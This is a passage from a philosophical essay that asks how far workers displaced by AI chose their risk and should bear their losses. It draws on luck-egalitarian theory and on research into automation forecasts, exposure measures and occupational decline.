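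A better test is whether the worker had reason to think one option riskier than another. She can know that without knowing the odds of either. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* allows for probabilities that are vague intervals, which are sometimes enough to show which option is riskier. Suppose the best estimates in 2025 put the risk of displacement between 30% and 90% for translators and between 5% and 20% for nurses. Translation was then riskier whatever the true figures, and Carla gambled by choosing it. But her choice might account for as little as a third of her risk (if the true figures were 30% and 20%) or nearly all of it (if they were 90% and 5%).

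If the range for nurses had been 5% to 40%, Ana could not have been sure that nursing was safer. In 2004, she was in a similar position with most of the jobs open to her. Taking a risk that can't be quantified can therefore be a gamble, but only if the person could at least compare it with the alternatives. It is much harder to say how much of the resulting loss she should bear, and even harder to call the gamble calculated.

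### Price luck

A person can choose a skill knowing exactly what it involves and still have bad luck in what it turns out to be worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Richard Arneson, in which a man took up driving before the price of petrol soared. His taste for driving is not bad luck, because he chose it. But he neither chose nor controlled the fact that it would make him worse off, and that may be what the encyclopedia calls "bad price luck".

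Ana's position is similar to the driver's, except that she sells the thing whose price changed. She chose to become a translator, and in 2004 she could reasonably expect people to keep paying for translation. Suppose her rate then fell from 12 cents a word to 4. Holding her responsible for the whole loss because she chose the skill is the same mistake as telling the driver that he chose expensive petrol.

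People who learn a skill in order to sell it know that its price can change, as the driver knew about petrol, but knowing this does not mean accepting any price whatever. The driver could fairly be expected to allow for ordinary rises, and perhaps to give up a few trips in a bad year. Workers can be held to a higher standard than hobbyists in one respect, because someone choosing a livelihood has more reason to investigate its prospects. The same ignorance might be reasonable in the driver but careless in a translator.

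Price luck can also account for only part of a loss. Suppose Carla started at 12 cents a word, and the warnings she read gave her reason to expect a fall to 9. If the rate then drops to 4, she took the risk of losing 3 cents, and the other 5 are bad price luck. If the warnings had described a fall to 4 cents as a serious possibility, she could not call any of the loss price luck. Carla may therefore have gambled, as premise 2 requires, but lost more than she risked.

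### Entering and staying

Foreseeability changes with time, and people can reconsider their occupation many times during a career. Miller argues that countries could not be blamed for their emissions before about 1985, but that this excuse did not cover later emissions. A critic of Ana's decision to stay in translation can similarly argue that she was not at fault for entering the field, but that she stayed at her own risk once the danger was clear.

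Merely staying in her job would not excuse a worker. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* counts a decision to do nothing as a choice, and Vallentyne thinks a full account of responsibility would have to consider all of a person's autonomous choices, since earlier ones shape her later options. Staying can therefore be a new choice, but seeing the danger is not enough to make it one. If Ana learns on Friday that software will replace her on Monday, her displacement is foreseeable, but she can do nothing about it. Without some requirement of adequate notice, almost every displacement would count as foreseeable, because most workers see it coming shortly before it happens.

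There is usually no exact date from which a worker had adequate notice of the risk. Translation software improved year by year, and Ana never decided at any one moment to remain a translator. A fair observer could at most identify a period by the end of which a reasonable translator would have started looking for other work, if there was any she could afford to do.

Even then, staying makes her responsible for less than entering would. Suppose Ana earned $60,000 a year as a translator and earns $30,000 after losing the work. If she had left in 2022, when the danger was clear, she would be earning $45,000 in another job by 2026. She would therefore have lost $15,000 a year even by leaving. At most, the other $15,000 is the result of staying, so a critic who concedes that she entered innocently can't hold her responsible for the whole $30,000.

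Ben had less warning than Ana. He had been working as a programmer for several years when ChatGPT appeared, and the payroll records that followed showed losses among young workers but not experienced ones, so he could reasonably have concluded that the danger was to newcomers. Ana could test the software on her own texts and watch it improve. Judged only on what they could foresee, her decision to stay looks more like a gamble than his, but after two decades in one occupation she probably also had more to lose by leaving.

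## What workers could have known about automation

Ana had no list of threatened occupations to consult when she became a translator in 2004, but a famous one existed by the time Ben chose programming in 2016. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, gave 702 American occupations a probability of computerisation and put 47% of American employment in its high-risk group. People who think workers should have seen automation coming often have this forecast in mind, so it matters how the researchers produced it and how accurate it has been.

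### How Frey and Osborne produced their probabilities

They started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills involved in each occupation. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best existing equipment could perform all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

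Next, Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent what they expected to be hard for computers. These cover perception and handling objects (such as finger dexterity), creativity (such as originality) and social skill (such as persuasion). They fitted a statistical model to the nine ratings and the 70 labels, then used it to calculate the probability that each occupation was automatable. The results sometimes contradicted the labels. For example, they had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a probability of 0.94.

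The researchers tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. The best version scored 0.894, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own judgments. If they were wrong about what would be hard for computers, the model would reproduce the mistake and still score well.

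Frey and Osborne estimated whether technology could fully automate an occupation over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Other economists soon reached much lower figures. A 2016 estimate based on the tasks in individual jobs put only about 9% of American workers at high risk, as Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) note in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*. So when Ben was choosing, expert estimates differed by a factor of five.

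### The forecast thirteen years later

These are some of the 2013 probabilities, including those for the occupations of the four workers and for the nursing career that Carla turned down:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 |
| Drivers of heavy lorries | 0.79 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
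| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Developers of software applications | 0.042 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Registered nurses | 0.009 |

Telemarketers had the highest probability of automation of all 702 occupations. For them, the forecast was in the right direction, since software can now hold a sales conversation over the phone.

A 2013 forecast put lorry drivers and most other transport workers among the first to lose their jobs to automation. People still drive almost all lorries, but the forecast may still come true, because driverless vehicles exist and the two decades it covered have not yet passed. However, a school-leaver who became a translator in 2013 to avoid the risk to lorry drivers would have entered an occupation more exposed to AI.

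The figures for programming depended on the job title. Frey and Osborne wrote that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", but their model gave programmers a 0.48 probability of computerisation and application developers 0.042, the same as painters and sculptors. Ben could have found support for almost any view of his prospects. The lower figure was misleading, since AI now writes working code faster and more cheaply than junior engineers do, according to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*.

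Translators ranked between people who pack boxes by hand and home health aides. This ranking looks wrong too, because language models now translate routine documents in seconds, while packing and care still require physical work. There were other warnings about translation, including a 2007 Reuters report in Frey and Osborne's bibliography headed "Google seeks world of instant translations". It appeared only three years after Ana started, but a company's ambition was hardly a reason to abandon a new career.

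The forecast did worst with writers, whom it ranked as safe as vets. Writing fluent prose is one of the things language models do best. People still write books for a living, so this doesn't strictly refute a forecast about full automation, but it does undermine the ranking. A student who relied on the forecast in 2013 would have wrongly expected machines to learn to drive a lorry across a country before they learned to write an article.

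The mistake came from Frey and Osborne's assumption that the main obstacle to automating creativity was stating human values clearly enough to encode them in a program. Language models got around this obstacle by learning from examples. Autor and Thompson relate this to Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A programmer cannot write down all the rules for a persuasive argument, and for decades that protected the people who could make one, until machines could learn the rules from text.

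Still, a forecast can rank two options correctly even if its probabilities are badly wrong, and this one ranked Carla's correctly. It gave translation a 0.38 probability of automation and nursing 0.009, so anyone who used it to choose between the two would have concluded that nursing was safer.

### How researchers have measured exposure since ChatGPT

Later, narrower measures estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up, rather than whether machines will take over the occupation. The most widely used comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET. As Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) explain in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI could not halve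 the time even then. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its tasks' scores.

Suppose a translator spends 50% of her time drafting, 30% checking drafts against a client's private records, and 20% meeting clients. If these tasks score 1, 0.5 and 0, her time-weighted exposure is 0.65. This means that AI could make much of her work faster, and as a result she might lose her job or earn more. It doesn't mean that she has a 65% chance of displacement or that 65% of her work will disappear.

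The 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is a convention. The translator's exposure would fall to 0.5 if those tasks counted as 0 and rise to 0.8 if they counted as 1. Using the Eloundou ratings, Mouchel and colleagues find that 36.2 million Americans work in occupations with exposure above 0.5. That number falls to 5.5 million when they count only what a language model can do alone, and rises to 74.1 million when they give full credit for extra software. They point out that no data can settle which figure is right, because it depends on how much credit to give now for software that nobody has built yet.

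Current measures agree well about which occupations are broadly more exposed. An index that Mouchel and colleagues built from the ratings of seven newer models ranks occupations in nearly the same order as the Eloundou ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). But some occupations' scores changed a lot, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86. If tasks that need extra software are given no weight, the correlation falls to 0.54.

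Much of the agreement among researchers seems to be about physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.91 to 0.92 between its own measure and the Eloundou ratings across 894 occupations. Among tasks that pass a test designed to screen out physical work, the correlations drop to between 0.38 and 0.43. Researchers can agree that AI won't soon replace roofers and still disagree considerably about desk jobs, the jobs people most want to know about.

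Records of what people use AI for provide a partial check. Among tasks with an Eloundou rating of at least half exposed, the ratings are barely better than guessing at identifying those for which people actually used Anthropic's Claude, scoring 0.543 on the same scale as Frey and Osborne's test. Low use of one company's product doesn't prove that AI can't help with a task, though. Some researchers now combine ratings with usage records, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that a combined score is not independent evidence that workers have adopted AI, because it is partly built from the theoretical ratings.

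Frey and Osborne found that better-paid and better-educated workers were at lower risk, and concluded that workers would have to acquire creative and social skills. The newer Eloundou ratings show the opposite pattern for pay, with average exposure of 0.498 in the best-paid fifth of the workforce and 0.177 in the worst-paid fifth. The two studies measure different things, since Frey and Osborne estimated whether a job could be automated, while the Eloundou ratings cover work that AI could speed up without necessarily replacing the worker. Still, a student who stayed at university to escape automation may well have entered a more exposed occupation, and it would be unfair to call that student careless.

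By 2025, Carla could have learned from published ratings that work with text was far more exposed to AI than bedside care, but not how much of a translator's work would disappear or when.

### Why exposed occupations sometimes thrive

Even a perfect measure of exposure would not show which occupations to avoid. Autor and Thompson compare two groups of American clerks who, forty years ago, both did routine work that computers were about to take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their numbers have fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their numbers have grown by 175%.

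They explain the difference by which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, leaving the harder problems, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' most skilled work, tracking goods and calculating prices. That left counting and stacking, which many more people could do, and the competition pushed down pay. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by about 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a figure varies.

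Two people with the same job title can also fare differently. AI takes over routine chores for senior programmers and leaves them more time for design, so Autor and Thompson expect their pay to rise. For junior programmers, AI takes over basic coding, which was the skilled part of their job. They predict lower pay for beginners but possibly more jobs, as people without technical training enter the field. The prediction of more jobs looks doubtful so far, since American payroll records show employment falling among young workers in exposed occupations.

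Autor and Thompson reject the idea that earlier generations could see automation moving steadily from less skilled to more skilled work and train to stay ahead of it. In the early nineteenth century, factories eliminated the jobs of skilled handloom weavers and created simple, gruelling ones in their place. Autor and Thompson conclude that nobody can predict exactly which occupations will thrive. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. If Carla had planned to work for forty years, most of her career would have fallen in the period they are less certain about.

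Carla didn't need to predict the outcome exactly, but high exposure alone would not have shown her that a large loss was a serious possibility. If software had taken over only the dull parts of translation and left contracts and poetry to experts, her pay might have gone up, as the accounting clerks' did. But she had read warnings about translation in particular, and that counts against her.

### What official career guidance covered

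Most people choosing an occupation don't read economics papers, but they might consult official career guidance. In the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, for example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes hundreds of occupations and projects how many jobs each will offer.

Frey and Osborne point out that the bureau's projections for 2010 to 2020 relied on historical staffing patterns and assumed normal technological progress, leaving out breakthroughs that might seem conjectural. This was true for all occupations, so a student who looked up programming or translation would have found a projection that excluded the kind of change that later mattered most.

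It is sensible for a statistical agency not to publish guesses about inventions, because it would soon lose readers' trust if it did. But this policy affects what we can fairly expect of workers. Someone who checked the official projections and found no warning about AI had done a reasonable amount of research. The projections were not a guarantee, but she had little reason to suspect that a 2013 paper from Oxford was more reliable, and that paper classed writing as safe.

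The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency runs a website, the Job-Futuromat, where anyone can look up the share of an occupation's core tasks that machines could already perform. Experts judge each task separately. Administrative employees score 100% and social workers 0%, according to Lergetporer and colleagues. The scores describe current technology, not future technology, and they can become outdated quickly. In the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, they still reflected what machines could do in 2019.

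### What workers believe about their own risk

Lergetporer and colleagues used these scores to test whether German workers knew how automatable their occupations were. In May and June 2022, they asked 3,012 employed people to estimate the share of core tasks in their occupation that machines could do. About 68% guessed too low and 21% too high, while 11% came within five percentage points.

Workers in the more automatable occupations made larger mistakes about their risk. Where machines could do less than half of an occupation's core tasks, the median guess was 20% and the median score was 25%. Where machines could do at least half, the median guess was 30% and the median score was 75%. The two groups therefore had similar beliefs despite very different risks, although workers in the more automatable occupations were slightly less sure of their answers.

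Some of these workers may have been less mistaken than they seem. The scores assume that people spend equal time on every core task, but a secretary who spends most of her day calming angry customers knows that her own job is different. Still, the question was about the occupation in general, and the 45-point gap is too large for such differences to explain fully.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the scores for their own occupations and compared their answers with those of the rest. The information made people somewhat more worried about their future at work. Among workers in the more automatable occupations, it also raised the stated chance of taking a substantial training course within two years by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6%, and the stated chance of retraining for a different occupation by 5.2 points. It had no clear effect on either among workers in the less automatable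 occupations.

The information changed workers' plans, most of all among those with the most reason to change them, but the changes were small. Most workers who learned that machines could do three quarters of their tasks still didn't expect to retrain. Respondents stated their intentions minutes after seeing the figure, and fewer may have gone on to enrol. All of them already had jobs, so the experiment did not test how students would respond. Students might respond more strongly, because someone who has not yet paid for a degree can change course much more cheaply.

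General news about automation may influence workers less than a figure for their own occupation. According to Lergetporer and colleagues' summary of another survey experiment, telling people that automation had not reduced total employment eased their worries but did not change their stated plans for work. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg found that people's responses to information about automation depended on their prior beliefs about the future of work, and that the same information could move their policy demands in opposite directions.

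A mistake can be common and still careless, as texting while driving is, so even if two thirds of workers underestimate their risk, a reasonable person might not. A better defence of these workers is that they chose their occupations years earlier and nothing had since prompted them to check their risk on a government website. That defence is weaker for someone who is about to choose an occupation.

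### What occupational decline cost Swedish workers

How much a worker could have foreseen also depends on what usually happens to people in declining occupations. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) provides the best long-run evidence. They followed the earnings of almost 900,000 Swedes, who were aged 25 to 36 and working in 1985, until 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation had shrunk by more than 25% since the mid-1980s. Workers in declining occupations included typists and telephone operators.

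In the study, workers who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less over 28 years than others of the same sex and similar age, education, pay and location. The loss was about 2% when the comparison was limited to people in similar occupations and industries. Depending on the comparison, the total loss was between one and just over two years of a worker's initial pay. Many people avoided larger losses by moving to other occupations, and employers could often reduce staff gradually as older workers retired.

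The lowest-paid third within each occupation did much worse, losing about 8% to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues suggest that these workers found it harder to get new jobs, in their old occupation or a different one. An average loss of 5% can therefore include much larger losses for the people least able to afford them.

The 1986–87 edition of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* sorted occupations into five groups by projected employment growth, from decline to faster-than-average growth. The study found that these American forecasts correlated strongly with later changes in employment in Sweden, so official guidance contained useful information about slow trends.

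Edin and colleagues adjusted some of their comparisons for the forecasts to isolate the declines that workers could not have expected. In effect, they compared occupations with similar official prospects, some of which later shrank. Even after they adjusted for predictors of this kind, employment in the declining occupations ended up roughly 18% to 33% lower, relative to other occupations, than it would otherwise have been. Careful professional forecasters therefore missed a good deal of the decline, and it would be harsh to expect a 25-year-old typist to have foreseen more of it.

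Adjusting for forecasts generally made the estimated earnings losses smaller. The researchers' model suggests why unexpected declines might hurt workers less than expected ones. When people see a decline coming, those who could easily work elsewhere never enter the occupation. Those who enter anyway have fewer good alternatives, so they are less likely to leave when demand falls, and they lose more. If that is right, workers who ignored a warning may include many who, like Dev, had little else to choose from. But the researchers did not ask anyone what they knew, and the adjusted comparisons also involved smaller declines, which alone could explain the smaller losses.

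If Ana had looked up in 2022 what happened to people in shrinking occupations, she would have found some reason to stay in translation. They typically lost a few per cent of their earnings over several decades, or about a tenth if they were among the lowest paid. But those figures come from Sweden, which spends heavily on helping people change jobs, and Edin and colleagues warn that machine learning could replace occupations faster than earlier technology did and reach skilled professionals, who had largely been spared. Ana could reasonably have prepared for a slow decline like the typists' and still have been unprepared to lose half her income in four years.

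## Whether a worker had a reasonable alternative

The farmer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example could choose between risking frost and risking flood, but her crop was in nearly as much danger either way. A worker choosing between occupations that software may take over can be in the same position, so a second job offer is not enough to make premise 3 true. Premise 3 also depends on how much safer the other job was and what the worker would have had to give up to take it.

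### The risk a choice adds

Dworkin's definition of option luck works best when a person can decline a gamble and keep what she has. Sandbu (2004) extended it to cases in which every option is risky. On his "least risky prospect" view, the risk of the safest option is brute luck, because the person would have faced at least that much risk whatever she chose. Only the risk she adds by choosing a more dangerous option is option luck. For the farmer who chose the frost, five of the 75 points of risk are option luck.

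Suppose displacement costs a worker $100,000 and the job she chose carries a 40% risk of it. Her expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $40,000. If the safest job she could have taken carries a 35% risk, her expected loss would have been at least $35,000 anyway, so her choice added $5,000, or one eighth of the total. If the safest job carries a 5% risk, her choice added $35,000, or seven eighths. Two people can therefore do the same work, at the same risk and after reading the same warnings, and be responsible for very different shares of their expected loss.

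A displaced worker loses $100,000, not $40,000, and the others lose nothing. If 100 people take the job with the 40% risk, about 40 of them will lose it. About 35 would have lost the safer job with the 35% risk, though not necessarily the same people. Since nobody can tell which five of the 40 losses are the extra ones, a natural solution is for each displaced worker to bear an eighth of her loss, $12,500, and to have a claim on others for the remaining $87,500. Vallentyne doubts that any such division of an actual loss is sound, but he also shows the problem with an all-or-nothing rule. If one option carries a 50% risk and another a 50.00001% risk, the rule makes the whole loss option luck because of a difference that no sensible person would notice.

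Jobs also differ in what they cost to enter. The encyclopedia suggests that how much of an outcome is brute luck and how much is option luck depends on how far the person could influence the expected value of her choice, which includes costs and gains as well as dangers. Suppose the job with the 5% risk requires training that costs $30,000 in fees and lost pay. Taking that job would have cut the worker's expected loss from displacement by $35,000, but left her only $5,000 better off overall. By that measure, she is much closer to the farmer than the difference in risk suggests.

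### If AI threatens most occupations at once

On Sandbu's view, a worker is responsible for less of her loss when her alternatives are riskier, even if her own job is no different. Someone who chose a job with a 40% risk of displacement when she could have had one with a 5% risk is responsible for seven eighths of her loss. If the safest alternative had carried a 35% risk, she would be responsible for one eighth. If every alternative had carried a 40% risk, she would be responsible for none of it.

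The argument from choice is therefore strongest when AI threatens only a few occupations and people can easily enter others. If AI threatened most occupations, compensating displaced workers would cost taxpayers more, but the argument would be at its weakest and could do little to reduce that cost.

It is hard to say how close the labour market is to the second situation. Mouchel and colleagues' counts of Americans in highly exposed occupations vary more than tenfold, and high exposure does not necessarily lead to displacement.

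Even if every option is bad, some may be worse than others. Hyams considers a famine in which nobody has a decent option, and argues that people then have even more reason to bear the consequences of their poor choices, because there is less to share. Sandbu's view can accommodate this. If the safest occupation carries a 60% risk of displacement and a worker picks one with a 90% risk, she is still responsible for a third of her risk.

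A few safe occupations may also have room for any one worker but not for all of them. Suppose 100,000 people are about to enter exposed office work, and nursing schools have 10,000 spare places. Any of them could apply, but at least 90,000 would still end up in exposed work, however prudently they all chose. This shortage of places is a good reason for a government not to tell the whole group that they should have become nurses. It is a weaker excuse for any one worker, who might have got a place because most of the others never applied. It doesn't excuse Carla, because a college had offered her a place.

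### Segall's revision

Anyone can avoid all risk of displacement by never taking a job. If we compared a worker's choice of occupation with that option, every displaced worker would count as having added all of her risk herself. We therefore have to compare it with the least risky *reasonable* option, which is how Vallentyne describes Sandbu's view.

In a 2010 book on health care, the political philosopher Shlomi Segall proposes that people suffer an injustice when they are worse off than others because of "outcomes that it would have been unreasonable to expect them to avoid". Luck egalitarians usually ask whether a person was responsible for an outcome, but Segall asks whether others could reasonably have expected her to avoid it. If they could not, he counts the outcome as brute luck.

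*Inequality, Avoidability, and Healthcare* (Knight 2011) reviews the cases that motivate this change. People choose to live in earthquake-prone parts of California, women choose to become pregnant, firefighters choose to enter burning buildings, and daughters give up careers to look after their disabled mothers. They all know what they are doing, so a strict luck egalitarian seems bound to leave them with the costs. Segall would have others share those costs, because it would be unreasonable to expect these people to act differently. He would not have others share the costs of someone who camps on the side of an erupting volcano.

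Dev resembles the first group, since nobody could reasonably expect him to stay unemployed to avoid losing a job. Carla had the nursing place, so the result for her depends on whether others could fairly expect her to take it.

Knight reads Segall's test as all or nothing and thinks this is a mistake. One buyer might choose a house in an earthquake zone because it is cheaper, while a more cautious buyer pays extra to live somewhere with no history of earthquakes. If earthquakes destroy both homes, the first buyer's loss was more avoidable, and Knight thinks the first buyer should receive less help. One solution is to use Segall's test to decide which options count and Sandbu's to measure how much risk the person added.

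How much of the loss a worker bears can depend heavily on which alternatives count as reasonable. Suppose Carla's risk of displacement was 40% in translation, 5% in nursing and 35% in an office job, the only other work she could get. If nursing was a reasonable alternative, she bears $87,500 of a $100,000 loss. If it was not, translation is compared with the office job, and she bears $12,500.

### What counts against an alternative

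A worker's own opinion shouldn't settle whether she had a reasonable alternative, because others would then have to pay for some very odd convictions. *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight 2021) illustrates this with Louis, a character of Dworkin's who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret because he thinks he would regret a life without it. Louis may sincerely believe that nobody could expect him to live with that regret, but his belief doesn't oblige others to pay for his tastes. Likewise, if Carla dismisses nursing only because she dislikes hospitals and would have hated the job, her reason is weak, though someone who faints at the sight of blood has a good one.

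An alternative is also worth less to a person who may not be able to carry it out. Vallentyne argues that the value of someone's opportunities depends on her abilities, including her ability to make decisions and stick to them. Suppose Carla had a 60% chance of finishing the nursing course and would have gone back to translation if she had dropped out. If she had enrolled, her risk of displacement would have been 19% (60% of the nurse's 5% risk plus 40% of the translator's 40%). By turning the place down, she therefore added 21 percentage points, about half of her total risk, instead of the 35 she would have added if she had been certain to finish. Poor schooling can also make an alternative worth less. A college may admit a student who struggles with arithmetic, but the offer is worth little to her if she will probably fail the course.

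Money and location also affect which alternatives are reasonable. A student whose parents will house her for three years can afford an unpaid course that another student with the same grades can't. Moving to another city is expensive too, and whether it is fair to expect a worker to move depends on how much it would reduce her risk. Hyams discusses Eyal's example of a woman who stays in a county where earthquakes are rare because moving to one where they are even rarer would be costly. If an earthquake destroys her house, it seems wrong to leave her with the loss. Similarly, if moving costs $10,000, it may be fair to expect a single 22-year-old to move to reduce her expected loss by $35,000, but hardly to reduce it by $5,000.

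Family duties are harder to assess. Segall treats a carer's losses as unavoidable if her relative depends on her in particular. If someone else could provide the care, he thinks her decision is admirable but reasonably avoidable, so she has no claim to compensation for the career she gave up. Knight objects in a review that it may still be unreasonable to expect a person to leave a relative to others. Knight seems right. If Dev had turned down work in another city because his mother was ill, few people would think he lost his claim because a local care home could have taken her.

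### Leaving a trade in mid-career

Anyone who criticizes Ana for staying in translation has to show that she had a reasonable alternative in 2022, when she already had eighteen years' experience. Suppose, as before, that she earned $60,000 a year and had twenty years left to work. If she stayed, software might soon reduce her pay to $30,000. If she left, she would retrain for two years without pay, spend $20,000 on fees, and then earn a secure $45,000.

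If Ana had left, she would have earned $790,000 over the twenty years, which is eighteen years' pay minus the fees. If the chance of the pay cut was 60%, she would have earned an average of $42,000 a year by staying, or $840,000 in total. So she had good financial reasons to stay, even though displacement was more likely than not. Leaving would have been the better choice only if the chance of the pay cut was above about 68%.

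For a 25-year-old with the same pay and options but forty years left to work, leaving becomes the better choice once the risk reaches about 59%. If both had read a forecast that put the risk at 60%, the younger translator would have had a slight financial reason to leave and Ana a reason to stay. Ana could have taken the warning just as seriously and still stayed, because she had half as long to recover the cost of retraining.

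These figures are based on two assumptions that favour leaving: that the new job is secure and that Ana can start retraining at once. If thousands of other translators read the same forecast and apply for the same courses, she may have to wait, as in Levy Yeyati's model of a retraining queue. People with few savings may not be able to go two years without pay, even if they would gain in the long run. That may partly explain why the lowest-paid workers in Sweden's declining occupations lost the most.

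However, a worker can leave an occupation without retraining full time. If Ana could have taken an evening course while she went on translating, or found an employer willing to train her, the critic's case would be much stronger. The longer she waited after the evidence became clear, the harder it would be for her to argue that the risk was still below 68%.

### Choosing when there is only one offer

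Premise 1, that the worker chose her occupation voluntarily, is plainly true of Carla. Whether it is true of Dev depends on what "voluntarily" means. *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice* (Hyams, 2019) explains the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's view that a choice is not voluntary if the person made it because she had no acceptable alternative. Dev took the call centre job because nobody else would hire him, so on this definition premise 1, like premise 3, is false of him.

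Hyams thinks Olsaretti applies the word "involuntary" too broadly. If someone considers an option carefully and acts on her conclusion, it is odd to call her choice involuntary just because the alternatives were bad. Choices are usually involuntary because somebody else threatened or manipulated the person choosing. Olsaretti also relies on judgments about who should bear which costs to decide which choices are voluntary, so her definition can't independently support those judgments.

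Poverty might undermine premise 1 in a different way. Gosseries (2012) agrees with Segall that people need a material minimum to act autonomously, and concludes that people below it are not responsible for the results of their actions. If Dev was about to lose his flat when he accepted the job, this argument would excuse him even if he had turned down a safer offer. But poor people often compare jobs carefully, and it is condescending to treat their decisions as not really theirs. It is simpler to accept that Dev chose voluntarily and to base his claim on premise 3.

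Someone could still ask why the lack of an alternative should matter if Dev's choice was his own. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides to do something, unaware that someone would have forced him to do it if he had been about to decide otherwise. The man had no alternative, yet many philosophers think he is responsible for his decision. Hyams concludes that premise 3 can't be a requirement for a choice to be a person's own. He worries that luck egalitarians added it only to avoid embarrassing examples.

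The best defence of premise 3 is that people have a claim to a decent option. When they don't get one, others can't fairly leave them with the results of taking something worse. Hyams objects that some people would have refused the decent option anyway. He borrows an example from Richard Arneson: if someone was determined not to take an umbrella to a picnic, the lack of an umbrella gives him no better claim to compensation for getting wet. Likewise, if Dev had always wanted to work in a call centre and would have turned down every safer job, he lost nothing by not having the choice.

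This is a good objection, but it applies to few workers. Most people in Dev's position would have taken a safer job at similar pay. It is also hard to say which job we should imagine offering him. He might have refused to work nights in a warehouse but accepted a post as a hospital porter, and Hyams himself notes that the answer can depend on which alternative we imagine. Dev's lack of options is therefore a reason to compensate him unless there is strong evidence that he would have refused any reasonable alternative.

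A critic might reply that Dev had only one offer because he neglected his schoolwork. Even if that is true, compensating him for losing the call centre job would only return him to the position he was in before, with few options because he left school without qualifications. The critic needs a separate argument for making him bear the loss of the job as well.

### A theory of what to expect from people

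Sandbu acknowledges that his view depends on a prior theory of which options are reasonable, and that this theory is not itself egalitarian and may even count against equality. If an alternative is reasonable when it gives a person enough to live on, then, as Knight points out in a later paper, it seems inconsistent to care about whether people have enough when deciding who is responsible but not when deciding how to share the money. If an alternative is reasonable when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, a similar question arises about efficiency.

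A luck egalitarian can answer that equality was never meant to settle everything. Parents who want to divide the housework fairly among their children still need some idea of what a six-year-old can do, and they can't work that out from the principle of fair division. Knight accepts that people can consistently value other things alongside equality, but he objects to building those values into the definition of equality. His objection matters for a pure theory of equality, but much less for deciding what Carla and Dev are owed.

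There are several candidates for the missing theory. In the version of his view that Hyams discusses, Michael Otsuka would hold people responsible for the results of a gamble only if they had a safe or nearly safe alternative that was about as good and secured a decent life. If every occupation carried at least a 35% risk of displacement, nobody would have had such an alternative, and a worker who chose a 40% risk would bear none of her loss, whereas Sandbu would have her bear an eighth of it. Zofia Stemplowska holds that a person has a claim to protection against a risk if her interest in being protected outweighs other people's interest in not paying for that protection.

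Martin Marchman Andersen, writing in the same symposium as Gosseries, also considers the cost to others. One of his three conditions for leaving people with the costs of their behaviour is that the behaviour generally costs more than the alternative. If the state spends $50,000 on training a nurse, and Carla's choice to become a translator instead adds $35,000 to the expected cost of compensating her, she saves taxpayers $15,000 by turning down the nursing place. This calculation leaves out the value of the work she would have done as a nurse, but it shows that a riskier occupation need not burden everyone else.

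The theories disagree about difficult cases, and Knight thinks that "reasonable" will remain a placeholder until someone defends a precise standard. But public officials already make such judgments. Unemployment offices in many countries decide whether a claimant may refuse a job because it is too far away, pays too little or doesn't suit her health or experience. Their decisions are sometimes harsh or inconsistent, but few people conclude that there is no difference between a reasonable refusal and an unreasonable one.

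Knight also objects that applying the test insults people who have already lost their jobs, because it means telling them that they fell short of what others could expect of them. This insult can be avoided, because Carla's choice could be reasonable even if she had a reasonable alternative. Translation and nursing can both be sensible careers, and a letter refusing her full compensation need only state that she could have had a safer one.

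Knight's most interesting objection is to measuring avoidability by degrees. Two hypothetical women love translation so much that they would have chosen it whatever else was available. One was offered a job with a 5% risk, and the other a job with a 35% risk. Both became translators, at a risk of 40%, and both lost $100,000. On the proposal above, the first bears $87,500 and the second $12,500, although they had the same preference, made the same choice and suffered the same loss. Knight would regard it as the first woman's bad luck that her gamble was easier to avoid.

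It seems strange to call a better job offer bad luck, since it gave the first woman a chance of security that the second never had, and she gave it up. But the offer was of little use to her because she was never going to accept it. It is hard to believe that she should lose $75,000 because a nursing college sent her a letter she never opened.

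## How much of the loss a risky choice can justify

Suppose Carla did open the letter from the nursing college, understood that translation was riskier, and chose it anyway. By premise 4, she should then bear the result, which could mean either the risk she accepted or the loss she later suffered. A colleague who started translating when she did, after reading the same warnings, may still have plenty of work in 2026. If Carla bears her whole loss and the colleague bears nothing, the difference between them is due to luck, and luck egalitarians usually object to such differences.

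### Sharing losses among people who took the same risk

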